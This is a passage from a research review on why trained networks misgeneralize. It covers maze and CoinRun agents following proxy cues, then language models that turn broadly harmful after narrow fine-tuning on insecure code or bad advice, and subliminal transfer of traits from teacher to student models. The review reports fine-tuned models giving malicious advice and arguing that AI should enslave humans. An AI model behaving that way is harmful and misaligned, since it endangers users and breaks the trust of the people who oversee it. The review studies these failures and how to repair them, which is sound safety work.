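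This happens because the network receives each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so a network can find a yellow line using only the green numbers or only the red ones. Suppose it uses only the green numbers and the background is black. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it can't detect the line, so it goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both, but the green line has the same green values as the yellow line it trained on, so it goes to the line and seems to prefer shape.

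To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, although many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. Preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in preference for the yellow gem (R² = 0.56), so colour channels explain much but not all of the behaviour. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

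Rare behaviour can also depend on the seed. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained only ten agents would probably have missed this.

### Whether the colour channel is data or learner

Here, the input encoding, including the colour channels, counts as part of the learner. If each pixel were encoded as hue, saturation and brightness, yellow would have its own hue instead of being a sum of red and green. Bencomo and colleagues similarly define inductive bias as the factors other than the data that influence what a network learns, although they vary the data's representation separately from the architecture.

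The encoding made two solutions available, but the backgrounds of the images also affected which one the network used. Agents treated red and green lines quite differently against textured backgrounds, while the results for the two colors were much more similar against black backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the textures were unevenly spread over the three channels, which would make one channel more useful than another. The backgrounds are data, so this would be a data effect working through the encoding. The evidence is indirect because the researchers changed the backgrounds in both the training and test mazes.

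The variation between seeds is also hard to attribute, because in these experiments the seed fixed both an agent's starting weights and the mazes it trained in. Either could explain why two agents with different seeds learned to use different channels. Training many networks on one fixed set of mazes would separate these explanations. A direct test of the encoding would keep the mazes fixed and change only how the network receives colour.

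### Early goals that survive later training

Brown and Young studied what happens when an agent trains on one goal and then on another. Their agents moved through 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 more agents. Another 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

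The test used 24 objects, with one new colour and two new shapes among them. Each agent faced all 276 possible pairs, with 100 episodes per pair. Its choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any colour, probably because the maze walls were also black.

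An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

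### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences by simulating a much simpler agent. It works as follows.

1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and a 0 everywhere else.
2. Give the simulated agent ten adjustable numbers, w, and let the value of an object be v = φ·Sw. The matrix S controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects another.
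3. Convert values into choices. Between objects a and b, the agent reaches a with probability exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in small steps that increase J = p + τh(p). Here p is the probability of reaching the goal, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is highest when p is one half. The constant τ stops the agent from becoming perfect.
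5. For a second stage, start from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to improve the match.

The fit uses 57 numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million weights each. If the goal is the only object in the maze, a training stage ends when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, and w has then changed to

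w′ = w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The term 1/τ − φ·Sw is the value that the goal still lacks. If earlier training has made the goal attractive, this term is small and w hardly changes. Brown and Young compare this to a model of animal conditioning that predicts blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward.

The table shows the results of applying the formula to their fitted numbers. We assume that w starts at zero and that each stage runs until it converges, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

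| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In every row, the values of the last goal's two features add up to 1.43, which is 1/τ. The cross feature accounts for two-thirds of this total when the agent trains only on a red cross. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60 when the second stage begins, mostly because it is red, so the agent learns less about crosses. The last two rows contain the same goals in a different order, and the value of a cross differs between them by more than a factor of two.

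Brown and Young measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and actual choice probabilities match. The error was 0.151 for their model, 0.204 for a version that used only the last training stage, and 0.368 for guessing. The model also had some success with histories unlike those used to fit it. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it had an error of 0.185 on agents with two stages, compared with 0.378 for guessing. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153 in the main comparison, so order explains little of the overall variation, even though it matters for goals that share a feature.

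The method resembles a formula for B(D, L), in which the training history is the data and S describes the learner. But Brown and Young estimated S from one architecture and one algorithm, so S also reflects anything that all their mazes had in common. For instance, black has a low value in S, but different wall colours might have raised it. To find out how much of S comes from the learner, researchers would need to train another architecture on the same sequences of goals and fit S again. Each agent also had only one seed, which matters less for averages over many agents than for individual cases such as the red cross and the red diamond.

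### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

Langosco and colleagues' agent seemed to follow colour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents followed whichever colour channel they had learned to use, and Brown and Young's agents usually followed shape. All three studies trained agents with PPO on pixel images. Brown and Young connect their result to earlier findings that convolutional networks favour shape, but Langosco and colleagues' network was also convolutional, so this preference can't fully explain the difference.

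One difference is the choice of colours. Yellow shares one channel with red and another with green, so changing a line from yellow to red removes only part of its original signal. Brown and Young's red and blue each use a single channel, and their fitted model shows no evidence that training on one made the other more attractive.

The two experiments also used different shapes. The original test compared one line with one gem, and the line often disappeared when the image was shrunk. Brown and Young drew their objects at the resolution the network received and averaged the results over many pairs. In their experiment, a researcher who tested only the agent trained on a red diamond would have concluded that colour matters more. The original test may have used a similarly weak shape.

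The networks, maze sizes and training lengths also differed. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents had 15 convolutional layers and trained for 200 million steps, while Brown and Young's had three and trained for 3 million steps per stage. None of the studies changed these factors one at a time, so the disagreement can't be attributed to either the data or the learner. The disagreement is still evidence against a general claim that reinforcement learning agents prefer colour, or that they prefer whatever seems simplest to a person, since colour would seem simpler than shape.

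### Whether inductive bias only breaks ties

One view is that data rule out some rules and inductive bias chooses among the rest. Taken strictly, this means that bias only breaks ties. Waters and Honenberger describe an early version of this view by Mitchell, who defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than strict consistency with the training examples.

A commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), a blog post about the size-5 maze agent, argues that this view, in which reward comes first and bias only breaks ties, makes a wrong prediction. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, an agent that always goes to the corner often misses it and does not earn full reward. Training should therefore have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese. Instead, the agent sometimes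 goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The commenter concludes that the network learned several goals, each active in different situations, and that some of them would not maximize reward on their own.

The objection works against the idea that the agent must have one simple goal that earned full reward, but it is weaker against tie-breaking between complete policies. The policy "head for the top right, and go to the cheese once it is near" finds the cheese in every training maze, just as "always go to the cheese" does. The two policies differ only when the cheese is outside the training region. According to another comment under the post, the agent found the cheese essentially every time when it was inside the region, so its behaviour in training may have lost it almost no reward.

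The growing-region experiment fits this reading. Enlarging the region penalizes an agent that only goes to the corner, but it never penalizes one that goes to the region and then looks for cheese. The second kind of agent fails only in mazes where the cheese lies outside the region, and there are fewer of these as the region grows. Both accounts therefore predict gradual improvement. Mini and colleagues' networks for region sizes 3 to 15 were all less likely to reach cheese that was farther from the corner, which also fits either account. So the fact that the location proxy persisted in this experiment is not good evidence that bias can override reward.

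CoinRun is a better test because the levels with random coins are part of training. When 2% of levels have them, the agent loses reward each time it runs past a coin in one of those levels. If bias only broke exact ties, any such level would be enough to rule out "run right". But agents trained with random coins in more than 2% of levels did better still, so the 2% agents must have been missing some coins they could have collected.

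The cost of those misses was small. An agent that missed a quarter of the random coins would lose only 0.5% of its total reward (0.02 × 0.25). A simple way to describe this is to suppose that training minimizes

(lost reward) + λ × (difficulty of learning the rule),

where λ is the strength of the learner's bias. Suppose that "run right" is easier to learn by an amount c and loses an average reward m on each level with a random coin. If a share α of levels has random coins, the agent learns "run right" whenever αm < λc. Strict tie-breaking is the limit in which λ approaches zero, so that any positive α is enough to correct the agent. With a larger λ, a rare penalty may not be enough. Real agents do not switch all at once as this formula implies, but it explains why a proxy can survive some punishment.

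Perhaps few researchers hold the strict view. One commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, replying to the objection, doubted that anyone does, because a network that memorized its training data would then nearly always win. The weaker view, that bias determines which rule is learned among those that do almost equally well in training, is consistent with both the maze and the CoinRun results. On this view, the number of distinguishing levels a developer needs depends on how strongly the learner is biased towards the proxy and how much reward the proxy loses on each level.

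## Language models that turn broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow harmful task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) discovered it by accident when they fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. None of the requests asked for security flaws. The models also gave malicious advice in ordinary conversation and argued that AI should enslave humans.

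The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second language model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so nonsense doesn't count.

Betley and colleagues also trained control models, which did not become broadly misaligned, as *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts. One was trained on secure code, and another on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), presenting the same vulnerable code as material for a security course largely removes the misalignment. This is a data effect, because the learner stays the same and only the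 context of the code changes.

The original examples fit two rules, "write insecure code" and "be harmful", and none distinguishes between them because every example is about code. The first counts as the intended rule here because it is all that the examples demonstrate, although no developer would want it in a real product.

Researchers disagree about why models learn the broader rule. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open and sorts their explanations into three groups. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already in the model. Others point to the intent or context that the data imply, and a third group points to the training process.

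### A narrow solution that training abandons

One simple explanation would be that a model can't learn to give bad advice on one subject and behave normally on others. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, ruled this out. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then added a penalty to the loss:

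total loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models on questions from other domains, such as finance, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best model trained this way gave bad advice on 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones.

The simpler approach of mixing the bad medical advice with good advice from other domains did not work, though the good advice should serve as distinguishing examples. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had barely learned the narrow rule.

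To find out why training tends to produce the general solution rather than the narrow one, researchers compared the two in three forms: a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to one layer's activations), a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

Efficiency means reaching a low training loss with a small change to the model. The researchers scaled each finished solution by a range of factors and measured its loss on the medical data. The narrow solution usually had to be larger to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

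Stability means keeping a low loss when noise disturbs the solution. They replaced each solution x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x and ε = 0.6, then x′ = 0.8x + 0.6y, which has the same length as x but points in a different direction. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

In a further test, the model started from the narrow solution and continued training on the medical data without the penalty. It went back to the general solution.

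A model that becomes harmful everywhere (the general solution) can predict bad medical advice better than one that becomes harmful only on medical questions (the narrow solution). This is possibly because the narrow solution needs an internal check for whether a question is medical, and occasional failures of this check raise the loss sharply. Suppose that the general solution always gives the next word of the bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69, while the narrow solution gives it 0.6 in nine cases out of ten, but 0.001 in the tenth, when the check fails. The narrow solution's average loss is then 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 6.91 = 1.15, which is higher even though it does better in most cases. However, language models recognise medical questions easily, so the check should rarely fail. Another possible explanation is that general misalignment is a direction with unusually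 strong effects. The general solution changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the narrow one did, even on medical questions.

The penalty does not cleanly separate data from learner, because it changes the loss, which is part of the learner, but also requires questions and answers from other domains. Removing the penalty once the model has learned the narrow rule is more informative, because the model then trains on the medical data alone and still moves to the general rule. The general rule also has a lower loss on that data, so the learner's bias is not just deciding between rules that fit equally well. In terms of the trade-off between lost reward and difficulty described for game-playing agents, the general rule does better on both counts.

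The amount of data also matters, and its effect depends on the adapter. A rank-1 adapter learned the narrow solution when trained repeatedly on about four different examples, and a rank-32 adapter did so with 15 to 25. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

Other changes to the learner have had little effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how the step size changes during training. No schedule gave clearly better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, models with lower training loss were more misaligned, so a learner that seems safer may just have learned less of the task. They tested only LoRA fine-tuning, so a larger change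 to the learner might still make a difference.

### Distance, format and length

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the fine-tuned model is more evil on some prompts than on others, even when all of them allow an evil answer. If the model had simply become evil, it should be about equally evil on all of these prompts. They argue that its broad harmfulness is ordinary generalization from the fine-tuning data, and that researchers can predict it before fine-tuning begins.

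1. They collected 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get an evil answer.
2. They ran each prompt through the original model and recorded the activations of a middle layer at the last token. They did the same for the prompts in the fine-tuning data and averaged the results to get a central point.
3. They measured each prompt's distance from that point as 1 − cos(a, c), where a is the prompt's list of activations and c is the central point.
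4. They fine-tuned the model and had another language model score its answers for evilness.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more evil answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The −0.73 figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best result. But the pattern appeared across many layers, and uniform misalignment would not easily explain it.

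The amount of freedom a prompt leaves does not seem to explain this pattern for the insecure-code data. The effects of freedom and distance from the data are harder to separate for the medical, financial and sports advice, because open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to that data.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues manipulated the data instead of only measuring correlations, by rewriting the same content in a different format. For instance, in a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, which also causes emergent misalignment, a question about the model's favourite kind of music became a request for a function that returns it. They also turned bad medical advice into code, and insecure code into advice. The code versions caused less misalignment than the advice versions in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

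The format experiment is good evidence for a data-driven cause, since the learner stayed the same. However, turning advice into code also changes its length and vocabulary, so we can't tell which property of the format matters. The distance result depends partly on the learner, because the distance is between a particular model's representations of a prompt and of the training examples. Another model could represent the same texts differently.

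Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of the standard questions. This barely changed the meaning but could shift the evilness score by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance did not predict these shifts, but a direction they fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier scores did, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

The length of the training answers can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce the misalignment from the first stage, and the model stayed aligned throughout the third. Brief training on safe advice seemed to have made the model resistant to the effects of risky advice.

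But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the realigned model became misaligned again in the third stage, so the apparent resistance was largely an effect of length. This explanation and the original one are both data-driven, but they involve different properties of the data, and only controlling for length could distinguish them. The researchers did reproduce emergent misalignment itself, though they tested only one model.

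### Influential examples differ between models

Influence scores, described earlier, can show whether all the harmful examples matter equally. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterwards, 45% of the model's answers to 44 test questions were misaligned. They scored every example for its influence on the misaligned answers, removed a fifth of the data and trained again. They repeated each removal with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order.

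| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Removing some of the harmful examples therefore made the model more misaligned. Training on the low-scoring examples alone still produced a misaligned model, but they seem to have diluted the effect of the others. The difference was larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on only 5% of the examples. The misalignment rate then ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which examples they chose.

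This difference partly reflects how well the model learned the narrow task. Training on the least influential fifth lowered the rate of bad career advice from about 95% to just under 80%. Dataset size doesn't seem to explain the result, because repeating some examples to keep the number of training steps constant changed almost nothing.

The influential examples were also hard to recognise by reading them. When the researchers removed the examples that WildGuard, a standard safety classifier, rated most harmful, the misalignment rate did not change significantly. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these properties worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

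All the OLMo, Qwen and Llama models that Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned, but the examples responsible differed between models. For two runs of the same model with different seeds, the influence scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own. The effect of removing a given set of examples therefore depends on the learner, which is an interaction between data and learner. Models from the same family did not agree noticeably more than models from different families, so it is unclear which part of the learner is responsible.

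Reddy and colleagues also measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples aligned with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, a random insecure example aligned more closely than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% in a fine-tuned Qwen model and 50% expected by chance. Insecure code and unrelated harmful answers therefore push a model's weights in similar directions, but how similar depends on the model.

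### Features acquired in pretraining

According to the persona explanation, models turn broadly harmful because of something already in them before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for it in four models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, most of which are inactive at any moment. For each model, they compared a copy fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subjects. The harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and weakened features for refusal and safety.

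Vetter and colleagues then strengthened single features by hand. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature linked to an "evil" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. These interventions show that some features can cause misaligned behaviour, although only about a fifth of the selected candidates did so.

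To find where the features might come from, researchers searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each feature. Many were about villains, domination or coercion, while others shared only a mocking tone. But the models' pretraining data are not public, so these documents come from a similar open collection. A document can also activate a feature without having helped create it.

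Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The researchers turned them into answers and added suitable questions, but the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers and less than 10% incoherent ones. In the same model, synthetic answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers, so both the content and the way it was written contributed. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant instead of creating a new one.

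*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this idea by intervening during training. It identifies a group of persona directions in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0%. The fine-tuning data did not change, so this drop is a learner effect. Adding the directions to the original model without fine-tuning it raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

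#### Whether a pretrained bias is data or learner

In the fine-tuning run, these directions count as part of the learner, like everything else in the pretrained weights, though the company that pretrained the model may trace them to its data. Finding a feature before fine-tuning does not show that the pretraining text caused it, because the architecture or training objective might also favour a compact representation of harmful behaviour. Researchers could test the text's effect directly by pretraining the same architecture with and without the suspected documents, then fine-tuning both models on the same bad advice. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to do this. An effect from the pretraining text is plausible, since Tice and colleagues found that changing the pretraining text about AI changed how their models later answered as assistants.

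Pretraining doesn't determine the whole outcome either. Using only the original model's activations, Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers were. How misaligned the model became on a given question also varied with the harmful dataset used for fine-tuning. The researchers point out that it would hardly vary if the original model determined everything.

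### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, the training data are harmful in some narrow way. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They used a "teacher" model with a preference for owls to generate sequences of numbers, removed anything that mentioned the trait, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then tended to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass from one model to another in the same way.

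Here the learner seemed to be decisive, because training on the same numbers changed one learner and not another. Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. In the experiments Anthropic describes, students with a different base model did not reliably acquire the teacher's preference. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, probably because both started from the same checkpoint.

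A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why shared starting weights could matter. In a simplified version, the teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and the teacher's weights have moved to θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student trains to match the teacher with a squared-error loss, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the step doesn't move the student away from the teacher, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different. The theorem applies only loosely to many of the number experiments, in which the teacher gets its trait from a prompt and not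 from a change in its weights.

#### Whether LoRA causes the effect

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. With a rank-2 adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers about its favourite animal. The rate rose to 50% at rank 32 and fell to 22% at rank 256. For other animals it peaked at other ranks, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

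They also found that the student needed a similar context in training and testing. With the rank-32 adapter, replacing the default system prompt (a standard instruction at the start of each conversation) with an empty one lowered the rate of wolf answers from 50% to 13%, compared with 9% for the original model.

Lawrence Feng replied the next month in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (2026) that the effect occurs at every LoRA rank and with full fine-tuning, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. As in other comparisons of learners, a method that seems unable to produce an effect may produce it with different settings.

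*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also produced subliminal learning with full fine-tuning, using plain SGD, though SGD needed a much higher learning rate. This contradicts a suggestion in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the effect needs an optimizer such as Adam. It is therefore hard to defend the claim that subliminal learning is only a LoRA artifact, but these replies do not undermine the finding that the effect can depend on the prompt.

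#### How much the models have to share

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need the same starting weights. They used small pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo families and varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did, and by how many percentage points that probability rose in those students.

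| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

None of these shared properties is strictly necessary, contrary to the original claim. But transfer between different models was much weaker in Pythia, and the earlier studies could easily have missed such small effects. The strongest cases of this transfer often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. In OLMo models, shared starting weights gave no clear advantage unless the pretraining text was also the same.

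In another experiment, the student wrote text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student picked up the teacher's preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer is less surprising, because the teacher's probabilities include those for words related to bears. In a version of this experiment, removing the animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

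The same study includes a useful crossed design. Tang and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from one pretraining run and used each as a teacher for each as a student. The teacher's checkpoint determines the data, and the student's is part of the learner. For most of the models tested, a simple formula described the results well:

transfer ≈ (teacher factor) × (student factor),

with a correction for checkpoints close to each other in training. In 13 such grids, the formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation. When the factors multiply like this, teacher and student interact in differences but not in ratios.

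A student model can also pick up traits related to its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how much the student's probability rose for every option. In 75.3% of cases, another option rose proportionally more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". All the teachers and students started from the same checkpoint. This resembles emergent misalignment because narrow data strengthen a wider group of related behaviours, but nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same.

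### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The evidence consistently indicates that broad misalignment needs both a data-driven and a learner-driven cause. The fine-tuning data matter because benign versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment. The learner also matters, since removing the persona directions prevents the effect even when the data are unchanged. Researchers mostly disagree about how much of the behaviour has a common source in the model and how much is specific to the dataset.

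Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction for general misalignment. Li and colleagues found this only for datasets in similar formats. In OLMo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In the model trained on medical advice, removing its own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. There may be one direction for bad advice and a different one for bad code, which would fit both results.

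The format of the training text may also explain why studies disagree about whether text written by people can cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues could not reliably cause it with such text, and they note that earlier demonstrations with fine-tuning had all used synthetic data. But Zhang and colleagues caused it with chemistry answers from StackOverflow, a site where people answer each other's questions. Most of the web documents Vetter and colleagues used were instead blog posts, opinion pieces and descriptions of fictional characters. Even StackOverflow's most popular answers caused some misalignment, though the least popular caused more, so some of the effect may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training rather than from harmful content in the answers.

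The effect of distance is also evidence against the persona explanation. Li and colleagues told four models to act evil, without fine-tuning them, and compared them with models fine-tuned on insecure code. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.08 for the instructed models and −0.75 for the fine-tuned ones. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. However, the instructed models' correlations varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69. The results also leave open a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens an existing persona mostly for prompts similar to the training data.

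## What each kind of cause implies for the repair

The kind of cause does not fully determine the repair. A data-driven misgeneralization does not always need new data, nor a learner-driven one a new learner. If changing some property of the data lowers the wrong-cue rate, that change is a repair, at least on the inputs tested, but changing the learner might have worked just as well. In the invented table from earlier, either change removes most of the wrong behaviour.

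Examples that separate the intended rule from the learned one can correct a learner's bias. Langosco and colleagues' agents preferred running right, and whatever the cause, placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels was enough to change most of that behaviour. Changing the training objective can also make up for poor data. Soligo and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep a model's bad advice confined to medicine, although the medical data still fitted the broader rule of giving bad advice on any subject.

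The trade-off described for game-playing agents shows why changing either the data or the learner can work, though it doesn't determine which to change. An agent learns "run right" if the average reward it loses on distinguishing levels, αm, is smaller than the learner's bias towards that rule, λc. If m = 1 and λc = 0.05, the developer needs distinguishing levels to make up more than 5% of training. If the learner's bias is half as strong, anything above 2.5% is enough.

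### What attribution tells a developer

Knowing the cause still helps with planning, because measured effects show which repair is likely to be cheap. If a few hundred new levels lower the wrong-cue rate by 80 points and a new optimizer lowers it by 5, the developer should probably make the levels. If nobody can collect distinguishing examples, changing the learner may be the best option, even if the effect is modest. Cost matters as much as effect, since another fine-tuning run costs far less than pretraining a model again.

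Knowing the cause also helps predict whether the fault will return. A repair to the learner lasts only as long as developers keep using it. When Soligo and colleagues removed their penalty and continued training on the same medical data, the model became broadly misaligned again. A repair to the data leaves the learner's bias in place, so the fault may come back when the same learner trains on a new dataset with the same gap. Later data can also undo the effect of earlier data. In Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, a small share of conflicting fine-tuning examples undid most of a model's earlier training to follow a charter.

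Finally, a developer may want to know whether other models trained on the same data will have the same fault. If several different learners all follow the wrong cue on one dataset and stop when the dataset changes, another learner will probably behave the same way. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in eight search models. If only one learner follows the cue, the dataset may be safe to use with others. Even when models share a fault, a repair that works on one may not work as well on another. All the models Paulo and colleagues tested became misaligned after training on bad advice, but removing the examples that most influenced one model usually had less effect on another.

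Earlier training can also change what a repair does. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. A fine-tuning dataset that repairs one base model may therefore teach another something else.

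### Adding, rebalancing and filtering data

Adding distinguishing examples is the most direct data repair, because training then penalises the wrong rule. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* separates this from another way of broadening a dataset. Suppose a network has to recognise forks. Developers can settle what the rule is by adding edge cases, such as forks with two or six tines, and deciding how the network should classify them. They can also vary features that shouldn't matter, such as the pattern on the fork's surface, which makes it harder for the network to rely on an accidental feature.

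Rebalancing helps when the data already contain some distinguishing examples. If a share α of the examples is distinguishing and the loss counts each of them k times, their effective share becomes

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α).

If 1% of the training examples distinguish the intended rule from the spurious cue, giving them ten times the weight raises their share of the total weight to 0.1/1.09, or about 9%. Rebalancing can't help if there are no such examples, and if there are very few, a large network may simply memorize them. A developer who knows the spurious cue can also design the data to balance it, as Yu and colleagues did by spreading the answers evenly through their documents.

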